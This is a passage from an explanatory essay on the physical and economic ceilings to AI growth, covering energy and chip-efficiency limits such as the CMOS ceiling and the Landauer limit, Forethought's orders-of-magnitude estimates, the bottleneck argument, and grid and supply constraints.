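The United States can generate about 1.2 × 10^12 watts. According to the first row, a machine that surpassed a single person would need 800 times that much. According to the last row, a machine that surpassed everyone alive would need 80 gigawatts, less than the 120 gigawatts of data-centre capacity that Tom's Hardware reports for the world today. The last two rows leave out memory, cooling and idle time, and Carlsmith's estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, but the first and last rows differ by 14 orders of magnitude in the power needed per person surpassed.

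Stiefel and Coggan expect the objection that a computer need not copy a brain's biology to match its abilities. They allow that leaving out the biological detail might save a factor of 1,000, but insist that equal intelligence requires equally complex computation and that clever programming cannot reduce this complexity. They offer no proof, and the claim seems unlikely, since a pocket calculator multiplies better than any person without simulating neurons. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) makes the general point that other systems might use far more or far less energy than the brain to do the same mental work.

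Their conclusion is about present hardware. They do not think superintelligence is impossible in principle, and they suggest that computers made of organic molecules might achieve it.

### Adding up the ceilings

Forethought adds its estimates for software, chips and energy to find how far AI could go in total. The sums correspond to three kinds of "intelligence explosion", which differ in how much of the work AI takes over:

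| What AI improves | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|
| Software only | about 12 orders of magnitude |
| Software and chip technology | about 18 |
| Software, chip technology and chip production, with energy from Earth | about 23 |
| The same, with all the Sun's energy | about 32 |

Forethought says it is less confident than usual in these estimates, and that progress could slow long before reaching the limits, for example because of diminishing returns or regulation.

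The estimates for software, chips and energy are each very uncertain, so the total for Earth is too. The low and high values below come from varying the assumptions behind those estimates.

| Part | Low | Forethought | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| Chip technology | 2.3 | 6 | 9.9 |
| Energy and production on Earth | 3 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Total | about 10 | 23 | about 32 |

The three parts are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, so the real uncertainty is probably narrower than 10 to 32, though nobody has assigned probabilities to that range. The low value for chips is the CMOS ceiling, which is a design limit, while the high value assumes a computer that performs billions of operations before erasing any information.

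Adding orders of magnitude also assumes that the three parts are independent. If better algorithms help mainly in larger training runs, as some of the evidence on scale suggests, software could not improve by the full 12 orders of magnitude unless hardware grew as well.

Even 23 more orders of magnitude of computation might improve performance less than one would expect from such a large increase. Under the hypothetical power law in the first section, where each tenfold increase in computation removes a fifth of the errors, the error rate would fall from 40 percent to about 0.24 percent. Under the curve with a floor, it would stay just above 5 percent.

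### From distances to dates

The H100, released in 2022, was 207 times less efficient than the CMOS ceiling. If efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, closing that gap would take 7.7 doublings, or 21 years, and chips would reach the ceiling in about 2043. Forethought's 2025 estimate puts the Landauer limit 6.5 orders of magnitude away, which is 21.6 doublings. At the same rate, those would take 58 years, and chips would reach the limit in about 2083.

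Other measured rates give very different dates:

| Rate of improvement in FLOP per joule | Doubling time | Years to the CMOS ceiling | Years to the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 to B300 at the same precision (13% a year) | 5.7 years | 44 | 122 |
| Chips since 2000 | 2.7 years | 21 | 58 |
| Nvidia's fastest chips, 2007–2025 (55% a year) | 1.6 years | 12 | 34 |

The fastest rate includes gains that cannot be repeated, and the slowest is based on only two chips. Estimates for Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, also disagree. By the figures given earlier, it is about 1.8 times as efficient as the B300. But Sharma compares it with the B200 using "sparse" speeds, which count the multiplications by zero that a chip skips, and finds that Rubin's peak efficiency per chip is no higher. On this account, Rubin's advantage comes from faster memory and better connections between chips, which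 peak figures do not measure.

If AI-focused data centres keep tripling their electricity use every five years while the world's total electricity use grows by 3.7 percent a year, they will use 10 percent of the total in about 2040 and 30 percent in about 2046. After that, their electricity use could not grow much faster than the world's supply. If the world's total energy use grew by 2.1 percent a year, it would take about 370 years to increase 3,000-fold.

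All these dates assume constant rates. Michael Frank's 2004 forecasts gave dates that were too early because progress in chips slowed, and it might speed up again if AI systems took over chip research. The dates are most useful for showing which limit comes first. At today's rates, chips of the present design would reach their limit, and AI would use up its share of the power supply, decades before anything came near the Landauer limit.

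### Whether slow parts hold back the whole

Vinding's bottleneck premise is that the parts of an economy that have stopped improving hold back the rest. He notes that world economic growth fell from above 5 percent a year in the 1960s to about 3 percent in the 2010s, even though computers were surpassing people at more and more tasks. Energy use and economic output have grown closely together, so he doubts that better software could cause explosive growth without an explosion in energy production. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) similarly argues that a superintelligence would still have to obey the conservation of energy and would need an industry full of equipment to collect and transport energy.

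Economists have a standard way to work out how tight such a bottleneck is. Suppose AI makes one part of the economy infinitely productive and leaves the rest unchanged. Total output can then grow at most by a factor of

(1 / (1 − a))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here *a* is the improving part's initial share of spending, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily buyers can replace one input with another. If σ is 0.5, for example, a 10 percent drop in one input's price relative to the other leads buyers to use about 5 percent more of it relative to the other. The formula holds when σ is below 1. The table shows the result when the improving part starts with half of all spending.

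| Elasticity of substitution | Largest possible increase in output |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0.8 | 16-fold |
| 0.9 | 512-fold |
| 1 or more | No maximum |

Vinding is right if the elasticity is low. Software cannot replace the steel in a bridge, which suggests that the elasticity is low for some goods. But software can reroute trucks, design lighter bridges and replace business trips with video calls, and people can spend more of their income on things that need little steel. Nobody knows the elasticity for an economy in which AI can do most mental work, and the maximum rises from 2-fold to 512-fold as the elasticity rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

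The formula also holds the slow part fixed, but factories can keep making more motors after motor efficiency stops rising. Vinding accepts this and says that scaling up is now almost the only way for such technologies to grow, so the disagreement is about how fast AI and robots could build machines, power stations and the factories that make them.

Motor efficiency has little effect on how fast energy supply can grow. In a sunny place, a solar panel takes about a year to produce as much energy as was used to make it. If people used most of that output to make more panels, there would be enough energy to double the number of panels every year or two, but the need for mines, factories, land and workers would slow this growth. Actual growth has been slower still. According to Infobae, the head of the IEA expects the world to add about 12,000 gigawatts of generating capacity in the next ten years,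 compared with 5,000 in the last ten.

The slowdown since the 1960s is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of it came from slower population growth. AI systems that could replace workers would have the opposite effect. So far, computers have mostly made people more productive at some tasks, but people are still essential for the rest.

AI is also a small part of the economy, so it can grow for a long time even if the rest does not. If AI-focused data centres went from using 0.7 percent of the world's electricity to using 30 percent, their energy supply would grow more than 40-fold even if total generation stayed the same. The bottleneck premise is therefore a better argument against explosive growth in the whole economy than against rapid progress in AI. It would apply to AI directly once AI used a large share of the world's power and chip factories.

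### What forecasters expect to slow AI

An early forecast, the 2020 blog post *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs*, shows how easily people confuse these limits. It calculated that switching a transistor took 1,175 times as much energy as the Landauer limit. It concluded that the energy needed for a computation could fall at most 1,000-fold, and that AI progress would slow in 10 to 20 years unless researchers found better algorithms. The post credited Nvidia's 2017 V100 chip with 7 × 10^12 operations per second at 300 watts, or 2.3 × 10^10 FLOP per joule. The B300 is 86 times as efficient as that at 16 bits and about 550 times as efficient at 4 bits.

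Chips have therefore already made most of the thousandfold improvement that was supposedly the limit, although transistors still use thousands of times more energy than the Landauer limit. The post's figure left out the V100's tensor cores, and newer chips use fewer switches per operation, partly because they work with shorter numbers. The post mentioned in its caveats that designers could reduce the number of switches.

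Recent forecasters name constraints related more to construction and finance than to physics. In the World Energy Outlook 2026, the IEA cites shortages of advanced chip packaging (the step that joins processors and memory into one unit), memory chips and power equipment. It expects these shortages to last for some years and says they "moderate our outlook" for data centres' electricity use, according to Asianet Newsable. It still expects that use to double by 2030.

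Power grids are another constraint. Infobae reports that projects totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts, including power stations, batteries and large consumers, are waiting for a grid connection. In Denmark, Finland, Northern Virginia and Texas, the planned data centres alone would need far more power than the grid can now supply at its peak, though the IEA does not expect companies to build all of them. A wind or solar farm takes one to five years to build, while Tom's Hardware reports that new transmission lines can take three to five times as long. Some companies have responded by generating power on site with gas turbines derived from jet engines, but these turbines are now in short supply too.

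Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker (2025), in *Limits to AI Growth*, list six barriers to larger AI systems: diminishing returns, a shortage of training data, doubtful profits, a shortage of power, accountability for environmental damage, and organised public resistance. They argue that the industry's responses, such as building more data centres, postpone the problems but shift the burden onto society and the environment.

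None of the six is a physical limit, yet any of them could stop growth. Bhardwaj and colleagues quote an estimate that raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of AI-written programs that worked from about 65 to 75 percent, and that a trillion-dollar model would raise it to just over 91 percent. Such a model is physically possible, but whether anyone pays for it depends on what the extra 16 percentage points are worth and whether a better algorithm can deliver them for less.

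Tim Dettmers's forecast that hardware gains will run out in 2026 or 2027 also concerns a design limit. Nachtrieb and Smith write about boiling oceans, but they expect other things to slow AI first, including rising electricity prices and a shortage of human-written text by about 2032.

Sharma estimates how far AI could grow on the present energy supply. At a realistic 10^12 FLOP per joule, all the energy people now use would support about 2 × 10^25 FLOP per second. The world's AI hardware in 2024 could manage between 1.8 × 10^21 and 1.1 × 10^22, roughly 2,000 to 11,000 times less. People need most of that energy for other uses, such as food and heating, but 1 percent of it would still allow AI to grow 20- to 110-fold without new power stations or better chips. Sharma concludes that how people allocate energy currently matters far more than how much is physically available. Takahashi and Hayashi,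 who derived a thermodynamic limit on learning, likewise call such limits "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware".
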